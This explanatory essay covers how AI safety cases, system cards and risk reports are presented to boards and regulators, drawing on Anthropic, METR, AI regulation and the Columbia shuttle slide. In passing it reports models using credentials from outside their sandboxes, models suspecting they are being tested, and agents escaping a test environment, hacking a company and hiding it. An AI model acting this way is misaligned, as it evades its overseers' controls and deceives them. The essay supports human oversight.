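# How to present AI safety cases and evaluation results to decision-makers

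## What is a decision-maker being asked to judge?

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, someone has to decide that it is safe enough to use. That person may be a chief executive, a board member, a regulator or, less directly, a legislator who writes the rules, and is usually not the person who ran the tests. Decision-makers rely on slide decks, memos, tables of scores, diagrams and short briefings that other people prepare. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to present safety evidence to people who did not gather it, but AI developers have only recently started. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares formats for AI safety cases with real decision-makers, so most of the evidence on format comes from other fields.

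### The documents

A decision-maker starts from evaluation results. An evaluation result is the measured outcome of a test together with the conditions of that test. For example, in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Reporting the success rate without that condition would leave out part of the result.

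A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. In their example, the top-level claim (the conclusion of the whole case) is that a chatbot open to anyone with a free account poses no unacceptable risk, because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. Writers often draw such an argument as a diagram of boxes and lines.

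A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, safeguards and known problems. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for example, that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks from its models and of how well its safeguards reduce them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models and rates the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". The company publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. A system card can be a long list of results with little argument connecting them. The risk report is closer to a safety case because Anthropic has to argue from the evidence to a level of risk.

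### From the test to the boardroom

In principle, a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision-maker receives it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that the reviewer and the decision-maker can each reject the case and send it back.

Companies assign these decisions differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, specialists draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The company needs approval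 from both bodies only when it relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the dangers other developers already create.

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually well documented, and readers can follow one piece of evidence from start to finish. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, because such a model might begin to speed up AI development beyond what current safety methods can handle. The automated tests were no longer much help, since the model scored at or near the top of most of them. The company therefore asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

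Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it possible already. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had a different threshold in mind or grown more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's survey section includes all of this, but the summary of results a few pages earlier gives the result as "0 of 16 participants". To its credit, Anthropic added in the summary that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it was in a "gray zone".

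Anthropic's test teams wrote an internal report, and a separate team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both the report and the criticism and approved the release.

The later risk report had different readers and addressed a different question. In it, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The report left out the five initial answers that had dissented, and all that remained of the gray zone was a remark that the matter was less straightforward to rule out than before. The summary table at the front describes the model as "far from" being able to automate research and the risk as "very low". This does not strictly contradict the system card, because the threshold had changed from replacing one junior researcher to automating all the work needed for research in whole fields, and a model can be close to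 the first but far from the second. But someone who reads only the table can't tell that the survey behind it was about the lower threshold.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its review on 8 May, about three months after the release. Its reviewers had seen the survey form, which few other outsiders had. They found that one of the five staff members had never directly withdrawn their original answer, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The form had asked about "modest" improvements to tools, but the risk report left out that word. The omission makes the result look a little stronger than it was, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still expect large ones to be.

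The answer options mattered more. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen people could tick that box and still be quite worried, but a decision-maker couldn't tell that from the phrase "none of the participants believed".

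METR judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It nevertheless agreed with that conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research. METR could report both judgements because it graded the clarity of the information, the rigour of the reasoning and its own agreement separately. A board member who hears only that METR agreed misses the more useful finding, that the report's evidence was inadequate.

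This reviewer was not wholly free either, because Anthropic held a general power to veto publication, though METR reports that the company made no redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies could remove non-public information about themselves, and some details that supported key claims were removed without an explicit note. Anthropic (2026) notes in its policy's change log that its trustees have been able to request an outside review since April 2026. They had not done so for the August risk report, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

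The changes in the Opus 4.6 case were mostly in the reassuring direction, which could be read as the company shading its evidence. But plain error is also common, and it can make a risk look higher instead. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) gave the alignment risk (roughly, the risk from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Until the company corrected the summary on 25 June, anyone who read only the first pages got the wrong verdict.

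### Why AI evidence is hard to present

Some of this happens whenever specialists report to busy people, but AI adds its own difficulties. The first is tests that do not resemble real use. The simulated network attack had no defenders, which made the model's task easier than a real intrusion. The test also limited computing, which made the task harder, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. So "3 in 10" may overstate or understate the danger, and a presenter who mentions only one of these reasons gives a slanted account of the result.

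Small choices in how a test is run can affect the result as much as the model does. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 make a piece of code run faster. With the company's standard supporting software, the best speed-up was 190-fold, slightly below what Anthropic estimates would take an expert eight hours. With experimental software, it was 427-fold, well above the estimate for forty hours. To account for this, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

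Models may also notice that they are in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This may well be a large improvement, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Any briefing should therefore give the percentage and the suspicion in the same sentence.

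Some of the harms at issue are too rare to test for directly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in their sketch, call a risk unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, each year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. If a system runs for *n* years without such an event, and the yearly chance is constant, an observer can say with 95% confidence only that this chance is below about 3/*n*. Getting that bound down to one in ten million would take about 30 million years. Developers therefore test for something else, such as whether the model has the skills an attacker would need, and argue from the results to the risk. The decision-maker has to judge that argument, because a test score alone does not establish the risk.

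The evidence also becomes outdated. One month after the 3-in-10 result, a newer version of the same model took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the institute also cut its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber abilities from 8 months to 4.7. This raises the implied growth over a year from just under threefold to nearly sixfold.

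Judgments about risk go out of date, as do the numbers behind them. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By the time METR finished its review of the February report, it had to add a footnote saying that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview. A partial remedy is to state in the document what would make its judgment out of date. OpenAI's framework calls for a written justification whenever the company accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

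### Two meanings of "narrative"

People who advise on briefings often recommend "narrative", which can mean either continuous prose or a story. Continuous prose, as in a memo, consists of connected sentences and paragraphs, so the writer has to spell out how one point bears on the next. A story is an account of a particular case or event. METR's review is continuous prose and mostly argument, while a slide about the afternoon a model broke into a network would tell a story in a dozen words without continuous prose. Evidence for one kind of narrative does not transfer to the other. For example, an experiment in which a patient's story moved legislators more than a table did is not evidence on whether a board should ask for memos instead of slides.

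### Four things a format can change

Researchers who compare formats measure different outcomes, which readers tend to confuse. Comprehension is whether people can correctly state the evidence and its limits. Judgement quality is whether their beliefs and choices match the strength of that evidence. Persuasion is how far they move towards the presenter's conclusion, and liking is whether they found the presentation clear, pleasant or useful.

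Whether readers like a format is easiest to measure, since a feedback form is enough, but it is a poor guide to the format's other effects. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence that they are. Persuasion is harder to interpret. Good evidence should change people's opinions, so a change counts in a format's favour only if weaker evidence in the same format would have produced a smaller one.

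An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A developer wants to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital networks. Testers tried 200 times to get such help past the safeguards and succeeded twice. The board's ten directors see a single slide with "99% of attacks blocked" in large green type, a short account of a hospital that used the model to repair its software, and "one hour per tester, English only" in small print. Afterwards, nine directors call the briefing clear and useful. Eight directors who were undecided beforehand now favour release.

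Someone then asks the directors what the 99% means, and seven misunderstand it, replying that a criminal has a 1% chance of getting help. But a criminal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a criminal who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate doesn't account for criminals who have more than an hour or who write in Russian.

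To check judgement, the developer shows the slide to ten directors of a similar company, except that the small print now gives each tester ten minutes. This is a much weaker test of the safeguards, so a careful reader should be less willing to approve the release. As before, eight of the ten favour the release and nine call the briefing clear and useful.

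## What do developers and laws put in front of decision-makers today?

Developers seldom publish the memos and slides that their directors see before a release. They do publish risk reports and system cards, and regulators and legislators often have little other information. Both kinds of document can run to about 200 pages, but most people take away a single word, such as "low".

### Inside a risk report

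Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary written the next day, the report is 186 pages long. Anthropic put about four pages of findings at page 9, then discussed each danger in turn. For each one, according to thezvi, the company sets out which models matter, what they can do, how they behave, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains.

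The section on misalignment, which begins on page 17, is the most formal and sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. A list of limitations starts on page 67, and the overall verdict comes on page 71. Putting the limitations just before the verdict is sensible, but few directors will read 71 pages to get there. Anthropic concedes important limitations: models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some kinds of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

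The headings have improved since the first report. In February, Anthropic labelled its first two claims "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", which are topics, not conclusions. In August it wrote the claims as sentences, for example that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A director can disagree with a sentence like that, and the contents page now also outlines the argument.

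Anthropic expresses its uncertainty in these headings almost entirely in words. It calls serious hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour in general "very unlikely", which is more confident than any of the four smaller claims supporting that conclusion. In those, Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice.

That can be good reasoning, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one, but it depends on how much the pieces overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is the probability a reader who started at even odds would reach from one piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same facts, it stays near 15%. A director can't tell from the words which case is closer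 to the truth, and would have to read the twelve pages of argument to find out.

The one-word ratings also lose information. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", it noted in the report that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A board would want to know how close that judgment was.

Ratings can also draw attention away from other findings. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had its bioweapon filters off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. But most press coverage led with the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

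Even attentive readers can lose track of the ratings between documents. For example, ai.rud.is describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but METR gives the February rating as "very low".

### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, begins with an executive summary. The summary describes the model's abilities in one paragraph, then gives verdicts on catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, in that order. It then covers cybersecurity, followed by everyday harms and the model's behaviour as an agent. This is a good order for someone deciding on a release because the worst possible outcomes come first.

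Anthropic states in one sentence that the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 remains low, and refers the reader to the August risk report. But that report covered events only up to 15 July, and its main argument was about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. A reader who wants the reasons for the verdict therefore has to read an argument about other models and check that it still applies.

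Much of the rest of the summary compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models. On biology, it "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1. Its research abilities are "at or slightly above" that model's, and its cyber safeguards are "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. These comparisons help readers who know the earlier models well, but a legislator probably doesn't. Small increases in capability can also add up to a large change over several releases. Anthropic partly guards against this by also giving fixed reference points. For example, it states that its measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

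Some of the reassurance depends on how hard people looked for problems. Anthropic reports that it has not found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", an extremely serious way around the safeguards. This claim would be much more informative if the number of testers and the hours they spent were given beside it.

But the summary also includes unfavorable results where a busy reader will see them. Anthropic reports that, with the extra safeguards it uses in production switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also reports that the model got worse in conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

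### The word "low" on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". The launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers safety and alignment after performance and science. The system card gives a fuller account. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the card's section on alignment risk as a "delta", an account of what has changed since an earlier assessment. The "low" rating therefore also depends on that earlier assessment, which is much longer.

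The rating's recent history shows how little information a single word gives. Between June and August, Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" although the model was still Mythos 5. It then used "low" again for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

Help Net Security reports that, over the same series of models, the share of scenarios in which models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A director who followed only the rating would have seen it worsen once, without a new model, and then stay the same while this measure improved more than tenfold.

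Anthropic may well have been right each time. The sandbox test is only one input, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings). The newest model's greater suspicion of being tested is also a reason to discount some of the improvement. But decision-makers who see only the word "low" won't learn about the improvement or the suspicion.

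Mowshowitz rejects the same system card's treatment of automated research and accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Whether or not he is right, a board would have to weigh that kind of objection without the argument in front of it.

### What outside reviewers add

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. Other outsiders review the developer's written argument instead of testing the model, and how much weight their approval deserves depends on what they saw.

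Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, begin *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by disclosing the limits of their review. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, that it made no redactions, and that they changed some minor wording after its comments but none of their conclusions. These disclosures take two short paragraphs, and a board paper could easily include similar ones. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, so later reviews may draw on more information.

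A published review can also cover a text that the public has not seen. In an earlier case, METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. When METR published its reviews, Anthropic had not yet updated the public version to match the March document, though METR expected it to. In an appendix to each review, METR described how it had worked and how the two reviews differed.

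Outsiders can also write the risk report. METR did so in its pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Because METR wrote the report, readers don't have to separate the evidence from the developer's account of it, though METR still depended on the companies for access.

Anthropic's August report includes about two pages, after the verdict on misalignment, in which Claude reviews the assessment. The assessment is partly about whether Claude models hide abilities or intentions, so a decision-maker shouldn't count the review as independent support. It may still help find errors in the argument.

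### What the rules require of form

Governments have begun to require some of these documents, but they regulate their contents far more than their form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish this information in a system card. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary about risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

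California requires summaries, but the law sets no length, order or template for them and doesn't require developers to state how confident they are. A sentence such as "the risk is low" followed by a reference to another document might well meet the requirement formally. The provision that comes closest to regulating how developers word their conclusions forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

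The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the main way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

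The random samples are a good idea because a reader at the AI Office can see what the model did, and the developer can't choose only the flattering examples. However, the Code lets developers choose how to express a risk estimate: as a score in words, such as "moderate", as a matrix of likelihood and severity, or in numbers. The public sees only a summarised version of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

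New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so large developers will publish a similar framework and similar transparency reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, who will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

| Document | Who receives it | Summary | Template | Statement of confidence |
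|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | The public | Required, for risk assessments and results | None in the law | Not required |
| California: risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The filing is itself a summary | None in the law | Not required |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | Required only for a public version, where one is necessary | None in the Code | Not required as such, but the developer must explain uncertainties and assumptions about use |
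| New York: transparency report | The public | Much as in California | None in the law | Not required |

The American rules may become more specific. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. *Trust but Verify* is also a useful model of how to organize a document for different readers. Its first part gives a general understanding, the introduction to each later chapter contains that chapter's core argument, and the details are there for officials who have to implement the law. A legislator can stop early and still have the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

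California is also moving towards outside checks. The governor recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November his expert group proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the state adopts the proposal, officials will receive two accounts of a model's safety instead of one, and somebody will have to decide how to present disagreements between them.

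### What the Commons committee recommended

No UK law requires developers to give anyone such a document. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but companies cooperate voluntarily. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release".

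The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that the evidence showed each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee wants compulsory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before developers deploy high-risk systems. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims, give evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system after any material change to its abilities, safeguards or use.

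Under this plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. These recommendations, as the Society summarises them, cover who supplies and checks the evidence, not its length or layout. They could still change its form a great deal, because if ministers set a threshold, a developer would have to argue that its system's risk falls below it instead of just calling the risk "low".

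The committee's recommendations don't bind the government. Members of Parliament get much of their background from the House of Commons Library, which prepares impartial briefings for them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) introduces the subject in a few hundred words on the Library's website and describes how AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to conceal it. The page gives no test scores or probability estimates, so a member who reads only that page will know about one alarming incident but not how often models behave this way.

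### Who is responsible, and what boards see

The EU Code also requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company and describe them in its safety framework, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, which is normally the board's job. Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, and it falls to people such as the executives in charge of research or products. Other staff provide support and monitoring. Risk assurance means checking for the board that the process is adequate.

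Of the four roles, assurance most affects what a board reads. The executives who own a risk usually also want to release the product, and an assurance function gives directors someone else who can tell them whether the assessment is sound. The Code also requires developers to give people in all four roles adequate resources, including access to information, but it doesn't prescribe what a board paper should look like.

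Developers publish their procedures for approving a release but keep the slides, memos and minutes private, so very little is public about what decision-makers see. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trustees, but this commentary is for the public and is not the material the trustees received.

Most of what is publicly known about boards is anecdotal. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that its board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Procedures have become more formal since then, but outsiders still can't check how well they work. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic has published how its staff answered the survey and who approved the release, but not whether anyone told the directors that five of the sixteen respondents had at first disagreed.

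## Do slide decks make safety evidence harder to judge?

The usual argument against slides begins with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing, opening a breach in the heat protection along its leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's structure. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

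NASA knew about the strike while the shuttle was still in orbit. A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage and presented their work to the Mission Evaluation Room. Its manager then briefed the more senior Mission Management Team. The engineers relied on slides from Boeing, one of which put the most important fact last.

### The Boeing slide

The slide's heading was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The data came from tests of foam hitting the shuttle's protective tiles, and engineers had used them to build Crater, a model that predicts how deep debris will penetrate. Near the top, the slide stated that Crater had "significantly" overpredicted penetration of the tiles' coating. That sounds like good news, since a model that predicts too much damage leaves a margin of safety.

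At the bottom, under a line saying that flight conditions were outside the test data, they gave two volumes. The foam that hit Columbia was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, about the size of a small suitcase, and the test pieces were 3 cubic inches, slightly bigger than a golf ball. That made the foam that hit the wing 640 times larger, which later analysis reduced to 400. With so large a difference, nobody could know whether Crater's predictions were still conservative, so the last line removed most of the support for the heading.

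The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of information. He proposed a different heading, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The slide had six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable difference in a calibration test to the 640-fold gap in size. The slide also referred to damage to the tiles only as "it", in the phrase "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity". A manager skimming the slide could easily miss that warning.

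The engineers had described their Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room took it to be rigorous and quantitative, according to a passage from the Board's report quoted by Tufte (2003) in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website. The engineers' 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the Mission Management Team meeting, which omitted the uncertainties. The meeting's leader hurried towards the conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue, and the officials did not examine the threat further.

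The Board thought slides were part of the problem. It wrote that condensing an engineering analysis to fit a slide inevitably loses information, and that a senior manager could easily have read this one without realising that lives were at stake. NASA officials also kept giving the Board similar slides instead of the technical reports it expected. The Board said this "endemic use" of slides illustrated how poorly NASA communicated about engineering.

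### The slides, the writing or NASA?

Tufte goes much further than the Board, calling PowerPoint inherently defective and wanting people to abandon it. After examining thousands of slides from many fields, he argues that either the software is at fault or nearly all PowerPoint users are stupid while users of other methods are not. He also describes the Board's experience as "a fairly clean test" of PowerPoint on serious problems.

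Nobody gave the same analysis to similar managers as a memo, so the shuttle case can't show how much the slide format mattered. People also studied this slide because the shuttle was lost, and thousands of equally bad slides may have preceded no disaster. Tufte offers a choice between stupid users and bad software, but a reader of his site raised another explanation by asking whether PowerPoint was the cause or the symptom. Managers who want short, simple answers may ask for slides for that reason.

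Other readers blamed the writing. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, pointed out that the unclear "it" would be just as unclear in a Word document. David Glover, an advertising writer, reduced the slide to three bullets: the tests used small pieces of foam, the foam that struck Columbia was 10–20 times larger, and we don't know how much damage this could cause. His version is far better than the original and shows that bullets can convey a warning. But "10–20 times" should have been 640 times, and someone who saw only his slide could not have noticed the error.

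The strongest reply to Tufte is in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account of how NASA worked, which describes failures that a better slide would not have fixed. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without them. The Boeing staff who ran Crater did so for the first time without guidance from a more experienced office in California, and nobody asked that office for help. Worried emails from other engineers never reached the Mission Management Team. A better slide would also still have been about tiles, but the foam had hit the wing near a carbon panel on its leading edge.

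NASA's written documents weren't much better than its slides. Managers used formal hazard reports to justify flying, and the Board found that many of these reports rested on subjective judgments, such as what someone "believed". It also observed that weak warnings get dropped from both memos and presentations as they move up a hierarchy. Long documents can fail too, as the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft later did.

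The accident is therefore poor evidence that slides are worse than prose, but it shows how a layout can make a decisive limitation less prominent than a reassuring result, even if nobody intends it. Farkas, in *Managing Three Mediation Effects that Influence PowerPoint Deck Authoring*, rejects most of Tufte's case and thinks the Columbia slide has unusually many levels of bullets. But he agrees that the limited space on a slide can change what people write. To fit a bullet on one line, an author may delete a word like "somewhat" or "partly", even though the idea needs it.

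Moving text that doesn't fit on a slide can also change its meaning. In Farkas's example, an estate agent is preparing a slide on the problems of selling a home without an agent. The warning "You must be prepared for a slow sale" doesn't fit, so the agent makes it the title of the next slide, where it seems to apply to anyone selling a home. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a limit such as "testers worked only in English". On its own slide, it looks like a general remark, and a director may not connect it with the score it qualifies. Farkas recommends continuing on a second slide with the same title, even for a single bullet.

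### Slides against speech

To measure the effect of slides, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the presenters who choose them. For example, lecturers who test their own slides usually believe in them. Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017), in *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, reviewed 66 earlier studies and found that none had controlled for such differences between presenters. Of 28 comparisons of what students learned, 17 showed no difference between PowerPoint and traditional teaching, nine favoured PowerPoint and two favoured traditional teaching. Students nevertheless preferred PowerPoint in 21 of 26 studies.

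For their own experiment, the researchers recruited 146 people, mostly students, to play the marketing chief of a retail chain and persuade a clothing company's board to sell its products in the chain's stores. The presenters studied the case for 30 minutes and had 45 minutes to prepare a talk of under five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to use PowerPoint, Prezi (software that zooms around one large canvas) or speech alone. Another 153 people, playing executives of the clothing company, watched live over Skype.

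These viewers rated the Prezi talks as better organised and more engaging, persuasive and effective than the others, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. They rated PowerPoint no differently from speech alone. In a second experiment, with 1,069 online participants, most watched a recording of one of the talks, while a control group watched an unrelated video. Viewers of the talks again rated Prezi higher, with no clear difference between PowerPoint and speech.

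The online participants also decided whether to accept the retailer's offer. Of those who saw a Prezi talk, 53.7% accepted, compared with 49.8% for PowerPoint, 45.5% for speech and 37.5% in the control group. The gap between PowerPoint and speech may well be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 4 percentage points in favour of speech to 13 in favour of PowerPoint.

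The researchers found no difference between the three formats in how well people remembered or understood the case, though they hesitate to conclude much from that. But people in the control group were more likely than those who saw a talk to name the company's ability to meet demand as a reason to reject the offer. The presenters may have had good answers to that worry, or a short sales pitch in any format may distract people from a real risk. The second possibility would matter for a board whose only briefing comes from the team that wants to release the model.

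This experiment is well designed, but its lessons for safety decisions are limited. Every presenter argued for the same deal, and the researchers didn't compare a strong case with a weak one, so the acceptance rates measure persuasion and don't measure how well people judged the case. People can clearly prefer one format without any sign that they understand more from it, and that does seem relevant to AI.

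Moulton and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to comparing slides with a memo. Guadagno and colleagues gave undergraduates the same statistics about a university football recruit as a written summary, as printed slides with graphs, or as animated slides on a computer. Students who saw the computer version tended to rate the recruit more highly, with some evidence of a stronger effect among those who knew little about football. The format therefore seems to have made the same evidence more persuasive. However, the experiment tested only one presentation about one player, and the students had no real decision to make.

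In another experiment they describe, mock jurors found lawyers on either side of a case more persuasive, and remembered more details, when the lawyers used slides. If this holds for boards, a release team with slides has an advantage over a reviewer who only speaks, whatever the merits of their arguments. Giving the reviewer slides as well would be an easy precaution.

### Do full-sentence headings help?

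If slide design matters more than the choice to use slides, the heading is an obvious place to start. Many presenters write a topic, such as "Placer Deposits", and put bullets underneath. In the assertion-evidence design, the heading is a full sentence that states the main point, such as "Placer deposits arise from erosion of lode deposits", and a picture, graph or diagram below it gives the evidence. Anthropic made a similar change between its first and second risk reports, replacing topic headings with claims.

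*Testing the Effect of Sentence Headlines in Teaching Slides* (Alley, Schreiber and colleagues, 2006) compared the two designs in a geoscience course at Virginia Tech. Two classes saw the instructor's original slides, and two later classes saw about 100 slides rewritten with sentence headings. On 15 exam questions about the slides' main points, the later classes averaged 79% and the earlier ones 69%. The researchers didn't assign students at random, but the later classes did worse on questions about older material, so they probably weren't stronger students.

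However, the questions were about the same points that the researchers had moved into the headings. The result shows that people remember what is in a heading, which helps only if the heading is right. The Boeing slide's heading was already almost a full-sentence assertion, and it was wrong.

In a stronger test, Garner and Alley (*How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension*) randomly assigned 110 engineering students to one of two sets of slides for the same eight-minute recorded talk on how an MRI scanner detects tumours. Students who saw the assertion-evidence slides scored an average of 9.39 out of 15 on an essay written straight afterwards, against 6.73 for those who saw topics and bullets. They also had fewer misconceptions in their essays (0.98 on average, against 1.54), did better on an unannounced test a week or so later, and reported less mental effort.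 Yet they gave the amount of text on their slides a lower rating, so choosing a deck by that rating would have meant choosing the less effective one.

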